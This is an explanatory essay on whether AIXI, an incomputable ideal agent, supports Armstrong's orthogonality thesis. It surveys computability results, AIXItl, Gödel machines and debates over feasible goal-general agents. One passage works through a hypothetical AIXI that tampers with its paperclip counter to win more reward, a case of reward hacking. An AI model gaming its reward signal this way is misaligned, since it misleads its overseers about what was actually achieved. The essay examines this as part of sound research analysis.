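# The incomputability objection to Armstrong's AIXI argument for the orthogonality thesis

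## What does Armstrong argue from AIXI, and what is the objection?

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. In this sense, a machine whose only aim was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples, could still be extremely intelligent.

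According to the orthogonality thesis, even great intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will work out the right morality and act on it. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), partly by appealing to AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no computer can run. Critics object that we cannot infer from such an agent which minds could exist in our world.

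Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient may start out intelligent, but it would not stay so for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Other goals are too complex for an agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check each time. Armstrong excludes both kinds. He also leaves out the lower end of the intelligence scale, because an agent can always be made less intelligent, so only the upper end needs an argument. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This is a claim about which agents are possible, not about whether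 an agent's goals would stay fixed as its intelligence grew.

Saying that something "can exist" may mean that it is logically, physically or practically possible, and these claims differ in strength. A train that travels from London to Edinburgh in a millionth of a second is logically possible, because one can describe it without contradiction, but it is physically impossible, because it would have to outrun light. A train that makes the trip in ten minutes is physically possible, because it breaks no law of nature and needs only finite resources. Whether it is also practically possible depends on whether people, or their machines, could come to have a method of building it. Practical possibility implies physical possibility, and physical possibility implies logical possibility, but neither implication holds in reverse.

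### How AIXI chooses

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) presented AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. AIXI describes how an agent would act if it had unlimited computing power but no prior knowledge of its surroundings.

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. AIXI's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

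To do that it needs to know what its environment is like, and it has only the history to go on. So AIXI considers every computable environment, that is, every program that takes in actions and puts out percepts. It throws out the programs that would have produced a different history from the one it has seen. An infinite number of programs still fit, and AIXI weights them by simplicity. An environment *q* gets the weight 2<sup>−K(q)</sup>, where *K(q)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that behaves like *q*. Each further bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation. (Hutter's own formula has the length of the program itself in the exponent. The difference is slight, since every program has an equivalent whose length is *K(q)* up to a constant.)

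Finally AIXI looks ahead. It compares policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes an action for every history the agent might meet, and works out how much reward each policy would earn in each environment that still fits. It multiplies each of these totals by the weight of the environment and adds up the results. Then it takes the first action of the best policy:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{\pi:\,\pi(h)=a}\ \sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} 2^{-K(q)}\, V(\pi,q)$$

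Here *h* is the history, π is a policy, and *V(π,q)* is the total reward π would collect in environment *q* from the present cycle to the last one the agent plans for. The sum is the expected reward multiplied by a factor that is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which policy is chosen.

To illustrate the formula, suppose only two environments fit the history, A with weight 1/4 and B with weight 1/8. The agent can go left or right, and it looks one cycle ahead. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while going right earns 0 in A and 1 in B.

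- Left: 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 1/4
- Right: 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 1 = 1/8

The agent goes left. If no reward comes, A no longer fits the history, and in the next cycle the agent goes right.

Now reverse the rewards, so that left pays only in B and right pays only in A. Left scores 1/8, right scores 1/4, and the agent goes right from the start. The weights are the same as before and so is the rule for choosing. (In the full theory the rewards come out of the environment program, so a change in them could alter the program's length and with it the weight. The toy case holds the weights fixed.)

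Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent only when it brings about the states of the world that the goal calls for. His argument relies on AIXI's ability to maximise that signal as skilfully as any other. It is fair to ask whether an agent that maximises a signal really has the goal behind it, but that is a separate question from whether the agent could exist.

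Armstrong also calls AIXI the best possible maximiser of reward signals, more successful than any other agent up to a finite constant. This is somewhat stronger than what Hutter had established. Hutter presents AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expects to hold, and reports as shown only the weaker result that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also describes a simple environment where the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. No agent without prior knowledge can be sure of doing well there, because nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where. I think the argument for orthogonality survives this correction, because it needs only a very intelligent agent, not the best one conceivable.

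### Where AIXI stands in the 2013 paper

Armstrong uses AIXI in the first of the paper's three steps, which concerns what agents can exist at all. He also describes a second ideal agent, a "Laplace demon", which is a supercomputer with arbitrarily large computing power and a decent grasp of physics. It sits outside the universe, calculates what will happen, and advises an obedient agent inside. Whatever measurable goal the agent is given, the pair will pursue it with the best possible advice. Armstrong concludes from these cases that "in the extreme theoretical case, the Orthogonality thesis seems true".

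The second step concerns human-level AIs, assuming people can build them. If the design contains an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, the builders can replace it with another. Many designs have no such function, so Armstrong adds other ways to give an AI a chosen goal. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, and an AI modelled on a human could have any of them. People also work hard at tasks they do not care about when threatened or paid, and a single program could work similarly, with a simple component that measures progress towards the goal and punishes the rest of the system when progress stops.

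Armstrong turns last to superintelligent AIs. His main target is the idea of convergence, on which every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers who want a goal G would do everything they could to keep their creation from drifting away from it. He also argues that if people could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would query the oracle about the outcome of each possible action and then take the one that served G best.

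Armstrong does not claim to prove the thesis for the AIs of the second and third steps. He says his results make the thesis more likely, and he defends a weaker version, that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. Most of the reasoning in these steps does not use AIXI. However, the case against convergence relies on one premise from the first step, that a superintelligence with goal G can exist, so a gap in the first step would also affect that case.

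### Why no computer can run AIXI

To apply the formula, a computer would have to find out which programs fit the history. In general, the only way to learn what a program will output is to run it, and some programs run forever without producing their next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A computer could keep adding weight as more programs produced output that fit the history, and the total would climb towards the right value, but the computer could never know how much was still to come. AIXI is therefore incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its choices, however much time and memory the program has.

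Hutter called AIXI "only asymptotically computable", which he took to rule out an implementation. Even that description overstates the computability of the version that plans over an endless future. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that this version, as originally defined, is not limit computable. This means that no program can keep revising its answer about what AIXI would choose and always settle on the right one eventually. They trace the problem to the original definition of value, which assumes that the agent survives for ever, and to ties between actions. If left and right had exactly the same expected reward, a running estimate might keep switching between them, and no finite amount of checking would show that they were equal.

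### The objection

One can now state the objection in full.

1. AIXI is incomputable, so no device in our world could run it.
2. An agent that no device in our world could run is neither physically nor practically possible.
3. AIXI's indifference to which goal it serves therefore shows only that great intelligence and an arbitrary goal are logically possible together.
4. A combination can be logically possible without being physically possible, and physically possible without being practically possible.
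5. So AIXI does not show that a highly intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal could exist in our world, or that people could build one.

The Laplace demon cannot be built either, since nobody can put a computer outside the universe. The first premise assumes that no physical process can calculate what programs cannot. Armstrong cannot consistently dispute this, because he holds that every known law of nature is algorithmic, with some randomness. The conclusion concerns only one piece of evidence, so it would hold even if the orthogonality thesis were true.

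No single critic has put the objection in quite this form. Its parts come from several places, including the discussion under a 2012 draft that Armstrong posted online as *General purpose intelligence*. One commenter there pointed out that AIXI needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which Turing proved no program can do in general. Another granted that almost any goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, but called this irrelevant because the two will be highly correlated in the AIs that people actually build. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, makes a similar complaint about the published paper, that arguments for theoretical possibility have almost no bearing on what is likely. Another post on the same forum, *orthogonality is expensive*, argues that full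 generality takes prohibitive resources, so real systems will give up some generality and, with it, full orthogonality.

The most recent related objection is to the decision theory behind AIXI. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), classical decision theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. The paper says this is not true of evolved organisms, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. The AIXI formula builds in this independence by putting the weights in one factor and the rewards in another. If the critics are right about evolved minds, AIXI's rewards may be easy to swap because of how Hutter set up the mathematics, and swapping may not be as easy in minds that have to be built or grown.

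Armstrong accepts the first premise. In the 2012 draft he already called AIXI incomputable, but the only problem he went on to name was that AIXI and its relatives "require incredibly large amounts of computing resources". This understates the difficulty, because no amount would be enough for AIXI itself. In the published paper he corrects this by calling AIXI and Laplace's demon "impossible in practice" and applying the remark about vast resources only to computable variants such as AIXI*tl*, which limits program length and computing time. He also softens his verdict on the thesis in the theoretical case from "trivially true" to "seems true".

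Armstrong makes this concession in passing, then adds the stronger requirement that the agents should be ones that "could actually exist in our world", whether or not anyone is able or likely to build them. To meet this requirement, he has the impossible agent design a physically possible mind with an arbitrary goal, instead of using the agent itself as the example of such a mind.

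## Can a computable program replace AIXI, and can it have any goal?

Armstrong responds to AIXI's incomputability in a single remark. He says that computable variants, such as AIXI*tl* and Gödel machines, "approximate AIXI's efficiency" and work with any reward signal plugged into them. If so, AIXI's incomputability hardly matters, because the argument can start from one of these variants instead. But the variant has to be highly intelligent and accept more or less any goal.

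### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter measured how incomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a program would need to solve them. A program can solve Δ⁰₁ problems without help and Δ⁰₂ problems with a halting oracle. The Δ⁰₂ problems are exactly the limit-computable ones. Solving Δ⁰₃ problems can 

require a stronger oracle, which decides whether programs that have a halting oracle halt. Solving Δ⁰₄ problems can require an oracle that decides the same for programs that have this stronger oracle.

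The table gives an upper and a lower bound on how hard each version of AIXI is to compute. A Σ⁰₁-hard problem is at least as hard as the halting problem. A Π⁰₂-hard problem is at least as hard as telling whether a program halts on every input, which is too hard even for limit computation. The last column is for an agent whose expected reward only has to be within a small margin ε of the best.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
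|---|---|---|
| Endless future, original definition of value | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| Endless future, revised definition | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Finite lifetime, either definition | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |

The revised definition adds up reward cycle by cycle, so reward received before a future breaks off still counts. With that change and a small margin for error, AIXI becomes limit computable. This helps Armstrong's argument, because an ordinary program can then approach near-optimal behaviour.

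Nobody can tell when the program has run long enough. Suppose that after a million steps left is ahead of right by 0.05, while environment programs with a combined weight of 0.2 are still running. Some of them will run for ever and never count, but others may produce a percept after another billion steps and put right ahead. If a formula gave the waiting time, a computer could wait that long and then act, and the near-optimal agent would be computable. The lower bound in the table rules out a computable near-optimal agent, at least for the machine that Leike and Hutter used to define the weights. Cutting the calculation off after a fixed number of steps and acting on the answer so far does give a computable agent, but with no guarantee that it is a good one.

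Limiting the agent's lifetime avoids incomputability, because only a rule that covers infinitely many cases can be incomputable. If the agent lives for a known number of cycles and there are finitely many possible percepts, it can encounter only finitely many histories, and a finite table could list AIXI's choice for each. Some program therefore does exactly what AIXI would do over that lifetime. In this step of his argument Armstrong asks only for a "theoretically implementable algorithm of high intelligence", and the table is one, provided AIXI is intelligent. But with percepts of one byte and a lifetime of a hundred cycles, the table would need more than 10<sup>238</sup> rows, and no general method exists for filling them in. The objection should therefore cite the table's size as well as AIXI's incomputability, since size is just as much of an obstacle.

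### AIXI*tl* and its proofs

Hutter designed AIXI*tl* as a program that one could write down. Its candidates are all programs of at most *l* bits, each of which gets *t* steps of computing time per cycle. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect. Before the first cycle, AIXI*tl* searches every possible proof up to a set length and keeps only the candidates proved never to estimate more than the expected reward as AIXI would calculate it. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining candidates and takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, a candidate could determine the action simply by overestimating its reward.

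The number of candidates doubles with each additional bit, so the computation time per cycle is of order *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Fifty bytes, about a short line of text, is 400 bits, which gives 2<sup>400</sup>, or about 10<sup>120</sup>, candidates. If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe were a computer that could run a trillion candidates a second, a single cycle would still take 10<sup>28</sup> seconds, more than twenty billion times the present age of the universe. The search for proofs takes additional time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

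Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* never overestimates its expected reward, and that its estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates either. This falls short of approximating AIXI, because a very capable program may have no short proof of this property, or no proof at all, and then AIXI*tl* never uses it.

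Jan Leike has stated that AIXI*tl* does not converge to AIXI, but a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt contains a later convergence theorem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that convergence depends on the strength of the proof system, meaning the axioms and rules from which AIXI*tl* builds its proofs. Convergence also requires that a program can approach the value of a policy from below, which is possible under suitable conditions on the rewards. Such a program adds up the reward it has found so far, and this total never exceeds the true value. Even where the theorem holds, it describes what happens as the limits on length, time and proofs all grow without end, so it doesn't establish how good AIXI*tl* would be at a size that fits in the universe.

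### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead uses proofs to decide when to rewrite its own code. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and, while running it, searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve a user-defined utility function better than continuing the search. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. If it never finds one, it stays as capable as it was at the start, however fast the computer.

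A theorem of the logician Martin Löb gives a reason to expect the search to get stuck. If the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the present machine has to show that what its successor proves will be true. But the theorem implies that a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The machine may therefore be unable to approve even a successor that differs only slightly.

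A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft doubted that AIXI*tl* or a Gödel machine would be intelligent even with unlimited resources, and mentioned this problem with Gödel machines. The convergence theorem partly addresses the doubt about AIXI*tl*, but the doubt about Gödel machines remains until someone shows that the machine could find proofs for the useful rewrites.

### The choice of programming language

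Convergence to AIXI is worth having only if AIXI is intelligent, and that depends on the choice of universal machine, which the formula leaves open. The universal machine is in effect a programming language. It determines the length of each environment's shortest program, and the environment's weight depends on that length. For pure prediction the choice makes little difference, because the data correct a bad start after a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that acts may never collect the data it needs to correct a bad start.

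Suppose the language assigns half of the total weight to an environment that behaves like the real one as long as the agent sits still, but gives no reward forever after it moves. Sitting still earns 0.6 per cycle, and no environment gives a reward above 1 per cycle. Moving then has an expected reward of at most 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 per cycle, so the agent sits still and never finds out that moving was safe.

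In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter used this kind of construction to show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave very badly. They also proved that every policy, even always sitting still, is optimal in the weak sense that Hutter had established for AIXI.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective, because the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it. He thinks this undermines claims about superintelligent software in general, and he instead describes intelligent systems as parts of their environment. In his account, how well a system can generalise depends on both its physical make-up and its task.

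This counts against a version of orthogonality in which one fixed mind stays equally intelligent as its goals change. But it doesn't identify a goal that no combination of hardware and software could pursue intelligently. Under Bennett's own definition of a task, the choice of which outputs count as correct is arbitrary. Armstrong can reply that he needs only one good choice of machine for each goal, but he would then have to argue that the agent is intelligent on that machine, because being AIXI no longer guarantees it.

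### Approximations that people have run

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2011) describes a working agent modelled on AIXI but much less general. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that use only recent history, and the full look-ahead with a sample of possible futures. The agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze, without being told the rules. The same learning method worked with a different reward in each game, which is orthogonality on a very small scale and at a level of intelligence far below the one at issue.

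Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, describe universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence. They discuss scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of agents and recursive improvement as pathways to superintelligence. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. This would let AIXI*tl* consider programs only 33 bits, or about four bytes, longer, because each extra bit of program length doubles the computation it needs.

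Very capable programs now exist. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Those runs didn't enumerate every program up to a given length, as AIXI*tl* does. Such systems are much better evidence than AIXI*tl* that a computable agent can be highly intelligent, but they lack the separate place for the reward that made AIXI's goal so easy to swap.

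### From utility functions to reward signals

Armstrong made a broader claim about goals in his 2012 draft than in the published paper. In the draft, he treated every goal as equivalent to maximising some utility function, called AIXI the best of the "utility function maximisers", and said that its computable variants work for any utility function. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI as defined can maximise only a reward that it receives through its senses. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue. In the published version, he calls AIXI the best of the "reward signal maximisers", says that its variants work for any reward signal, and requires the goal to be "measurable".

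The correction matters because a signal can differ from what it is supposed to measure. Suppose someone wants AIXI to make paperclips and connects its reward to a paperclip counter. Making paperclips earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle. The agent could instead spend one cycle tampering with the counter, earning nothing, and then earn 1 in every later cycle. Over ten cycles, production yields 5 and tampering yields 9, so AIXI will tamper if it has learned that tampering works. Another commenter on the draft doubted that anyone could make AIXI maximise paperclips without it also looking for ways to show itself images of paperclips.

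Armstrong avoids this by stipulating that only achieving the goal earns the reward. He also says informally that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Together, these imply that an AIXI with an incorruptible counter has the goal of making paperclips, since it would make them wherever it started. With a corruptible counter, it would reach a high reading from every starting position instead. The agent's goal therefore depends on whether the counter can be corrupted. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal in a footnote.

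Writing a paperclip goal directly into AIXI is also hard. AIXI represents the world by infinitely many programs, which have nothing in common except that they turn actions into percepts. One may simulate atoms, and another may follow rules that resemble no physics. The goal would need a rule for finding the paperclips inside each program.

### What "any goal" can mean

In 2012 Alex Mennen described the same danger of tampering in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, and recounted an earlier proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a single utility for the agent's entire sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter have now worked out a general theory of this kind. They keep AIXI's weights and let the agent choose the policy with the highest expected utility:

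$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\int u\,dP_{\pi}$$

Here *P*<sub>π</sub> is the probability that the weighted environments together assign to each history if the agent follows π, and *u* is a utility function that scores whole histories. The agent does not need to receive any reward. The theory covers, for example, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists whenever *u* is continuous, meaning that two histories with a long enough beginning in common must have nearly the same utility. They also give an example with no best policy. An agent is rewarded only for its first press of a button, and a first press at time *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. Pressing at time 2 earns 0.5, and pressing at time 100 earns 0.99. There is no best policy because waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets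 nothing. The utility function is not continuous, because the history in which the agent never presses is worth 0, while histories that match it for a million steps and then include a press are worth almost 1.

This example is a weak objection to Armstrong's thesis, which does not require a perfect agent. An agent that accepts a result within 0.01 of the upper limit can press at time 100, and it would pursue the goal very well.

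A second complication affects ordinary goals. Some environment programs stop producing percepts, so the utility function has to score a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. If the ending means death, with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. They also consider treating the ending as ignorance about what follows and assuming the worst reward the environment can give, which here is 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe one. The same rewards can thus lead to opposite choices, so a list of rewards does not fully specify a goal.

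"Any goal" also can't be taken literally. As a commenter on the draft noted, there are uncountably many ways to rank the possible states of the world, but any language can express only countably many of them. Almost all goals in this sense have no finite description, so no computer could store them. Armstrong's condition that goals be of feasible complexity already excludes these, and nobody who worries about an AI's goals has them in mind.

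The more serious restriction is that even Wyeth and Hutter's utility function scores what the agent does and perceives, so it can express a goal about the outside world only as far as the agent's history reveals whether the goal has been met. According to Arbital's article *Orthogonality Thesis*, it would not be easy to make AIXI*tl* care about creating massive diamonds rather than some function of its sensory data. The article does not count this against the thesis, which requires only that at least one possible agent of any design have the goal. That is a fair defence of the thesis, but it means that the example of an agent with such a goal has to be some design other than AIXI*tl*.

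## Does the argument reach agents that could exist in our world?

If AIXI*tl* cannot serve as the example, the argument needs another design, and Armstrong leaves that choice to an imaginary AIXI-like being with goal G and impossible resources. The being's task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G there. It produces the most effective agent our world allows, which is the highly intelligent real-world agent that the thesis requires.

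For Armstrong, a machine that obeys the laws of physics is physically possible even if its designer is impossible in practice. Similarly, a perfect chess player can't exist, but the best page of chess advice such a player could write would be an ordinary page.

### Seven claims for a denier

According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis has to say that there is a goal G for which all of the following hold:

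1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and thorough knowledge of AI.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
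5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong, and says the last ones all follow from the first and only illustrate its strength. But if they follow from it, someone who already accepts the first claim takes on nothing new by accepting the rest, as a commenter on his 2012 draft pointed out. Someone who denies the thesis thinks most goals conflict with intelligence in some hidden way, as "I want to be stupider" does openly, and the other claims then follow at once. The draft also said that we could treat the thesis as established in the theoretical case until someone produced such a G with strong arguments. The published paper drops that sentence.

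The list can still help if there is separate evidence against one of the later claims, since a false consequence refutes whatever it follows from. Armstrong picks claim 4, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. This is his best choice, because human societies exist and the claim doesn't involve an incomputable being. In a footnote he adds that a threat could motivate a society to design an algorithm with goal G, for example if a powerful and truthful being promised great goods for success and destruction for failure. But a society under threat wants to survive, and would pursue G only as a means to that. The example is therefore good evidence that a lot of intelligence can serve many different goals, but weaker evidence that those goals could be final.

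Another commenter objected that "there is some goal G" covers a vast number of cases, so the denial is weaker than the list makes it seem. That is true of the denial as Armstrong words it. But his thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so one exotic exception would not refute it. Claim 1 would have to hold for a large class of ordinary goals.

### The best program that fits

The ideal designer turns out to be unnecessary. Choose a program length of *L* bits and a computing time of *T* steps per decision that some physically possible machine could supply. There are 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> − 1 programs of at most *L* bits, counting the empty one. Let each of them control the machine in the same range of starting situations, and treat a program that has not chosen an action after *T* steps as doing nothing. Then score each program by how far it achieves G on average. A finite list of scores has a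 highest score, so there is a best program for G:

$$p^{*}_{G}=\arg\max_{|p|\le L} S_G(p,T)$$

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p*, and *S<sub>G</sub>(p,T)* is its score when it has *T* steps per decision. The definition doesn't require anyone to find the best program, so AIXI's incomputability is not a problem here. The score can also count paperclips in the world instead of readings on a paperclip counter, which avoids the trouble with reward signals.

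However, a finite list has a best entry even when every entry is bad. The best chess program that fits into twenty bits is still hopeless at chess. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the best program scores 0.9 for one goal and 0.03 for another. The ideal designer would deliver both programs, and each would be the most effective agent possible in our world for its goal. The low score might mean the second goal is hard for any agent to achieve, or it might mean no program within the limits can combine that goal with much skill, which is what people who deny the orthogonality thesis believe.

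Armstrong writes only that the trained AI can exist "if the super-agent can succeed". Claim 2 is that the super-agent cannot succeed, so calling claim 2 extraordinary assumes what the thought experiment was supposed to show.

What the argument lacks is a premise about cost: if a feasible intelligent agent exists for one goal, then one exists for nearly any other goal at little extra cost. Let *c<sub>G</sub>(s)* be the least computing power with which any agent can reach level of intelligence *s* while having final goal G, and let H be a goal that some feasible agent of that level has. The premise says that, for nearly every G,

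$$c_G(s)\le(1+\delta)\,c_H(s)$$

where δ is small. If an agent with goal H needs 100 units of computing power and δ is 0.05, an agent with goal G needs at most 105. Humans are feasible agents of at least human intelligence, and Armstrong assumes throughout that AIs of that level are possible. Together with the premise, this would give him intelligent real-world agents with nearly any goal, and no AIXI.

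### Turning one mind's skill to another goal

Armstrong's Oracle argument supports this premise. In it, a human-level AI with goal G consults a superintelligent oracle. The only extra resources needed are those to run the human-level AI, which should be small compared with the oracle's. He adds that any superintelligence has to look ahead, predict the results of its actions and choose among them. On the view he opposes, an AI with the right goals has this general skill but automatically loses it when its goals change.

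However, the human-level AI could not ask about every possible plan. Either it comes up with candidates itself, which limits the system to the plans it can think of, or it asks the oracle which plan would serve G best. The oracle would then have to search for plans by any criterion, as well as predict their results, and assuming such an oracle is close to assuming the premise. The argument does show that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that an AI could predict and plan for any questioner, because such an AI would make goals easy to swap.

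Arbital reaches a similar conclusion without an oracle. Suppose that aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many, and neither question would pose any special difficulty. We would still grow food, because starving people make few paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two questions, so it should be able to answer them as well as we could.

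The orthogonality thesis is only that wanting something adds no difficulty beyond that of getting it. Some goals are too hard for us to achieve, however much we were paid. Arbital gives the example of making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical summary) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do that for money, so failing at it doesn't make an agent less intelligent.

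The paid human does have other motives, such as curiosity, which helped to make that human intelligent. Arbital argues that a pure paperclip maximiser, without such motives, would still study electromagnetism, because if we can see that physics research would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser can see it too. This explains why an agent that already understands the value of research would pursue it. It is less clear how an agent that starts out ignorant would come to understand that value. The example of the aliens doesn't show how, because they make their offer to educated adults.

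A self-improving paperclip maximiser must also stay devoted to paperclips while redesigning its own mind, which a person who works for pay does not have to do. Arbital accepts that if keeping a goal this way were especially hard for most goals, it would count against the thesis.

### Do all goals have affordable versions?

Like Armstrong, Arbital's article starts from ideal agents, but it draws a more careful conclusion. One can write down formulas for agents, larger than their environments, that optimise any given goal, but these agents use enormous computing power. The article argues that there is no known reason to expect feasible versions of agents that maximise worthwhile happiness but not of agents that maximise paperclips.

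The simplest of these formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves, so they don't show whether self-reflection would force an agent towards particular goals. To address this, Arbital turns to research on "tiling" agents, which can approve successors that share their goals. By early 2017 this work had produced specifications of agents that reason about themselves, keep their goals stable and cope with uncertainty about mathematics, and every specification left the utility function open. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would therefore have to say that researchers can make these procedures efficient for an agent that protects all sapient life, but never for one that makes paperclips.

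Those agents are far from feasible, since their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. If the time were exactly 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> for statements of size *n*, then size 10 would take 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. Nearly all the work of making such an agent feasible remains, and the agent's goal could begin to matter at any stage of that work. The reply is right that anyone who denies the thesis should give a reason why it would, but the lack of a known reason is weak evidence that it wouldn't when nobody knows how to do the work.

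In the comments, a critic who appears to be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the orthogonality of unbounded agents the only robust argument for the thesis, and noted that it has no bearing on efficiency. He then offered some candidate reasons:

- A large mind may contain many internal processes, some of which come to promote their own spread. Suppressing them takes constant effort, and a system that simply wants to expand its influence might be able to spend less on it.
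- Useful algorithms may be built around optimising sensory signals. Directing them at anything else could then use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources.
- Behaviour at some level of organisation may have to reflect the agent's goals, so that more complex goals cost at least slightly more to pursue.

All of these bear on the premise, because each would make *c<sub>G</sub>(s)* depend on G. Christiano thought they were more likely to disadvantage an agent with human values than one that wants paperclips. He didn't claim to know that any of these disadvantages is real, and his main point was that nobody understands the matter well enough to be 99% confident.

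Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a leading defender of the thesis, proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, that the gap should shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He also estimated that in a race between two projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

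### The price of generality

Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, argued that if every superintelligence inevitably converged on one true morality, its creators could do nothing to prevent it. Yudkowsky added in a comment that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must think it possible to build a system that generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by one particular criterion, but mysteriously impossible to build one that uses any other.

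A commenter answered that this recipe achieves incredibly little for the computation it uses. Even with 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second, which would probably be enough for a superintelligent mind, an agent using it would be "dumber than a housecat" at many tasks. For example, ten possible actions at each of fifty steps give 10<sup>50</sup> sequences, and a machine checking 10<sup>40</sup> of them a second would need more than three hundred years. Feasible minds have to exploit the structure of a problem, for instance by working backwards from the desired result, and the commenter pointed out that this is far easier for some goals than for others.

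This is a good objection to using the recipe as a blueprint, but it only partly undermines the premise. Where working backwards is hard, it is hard for anyone, including a human the aliens pay, so the difficulty comes from the goal. The premise would fail if the shortcuts that make a mind generally intelligent worked only with certain final goals, but the commenter did not argue for that.

Wei Dai, another participant, considered the possibility that the only practical routes to superintelligence were methods that severely limit the goals it could have, such as evolution or letting uploaded human minds modify themselves. Attempts to build general-purpose planners and oracles might fail until a superintelligence already existed. In that case, people could not build most of the agents in question, but they might still be physically possible.

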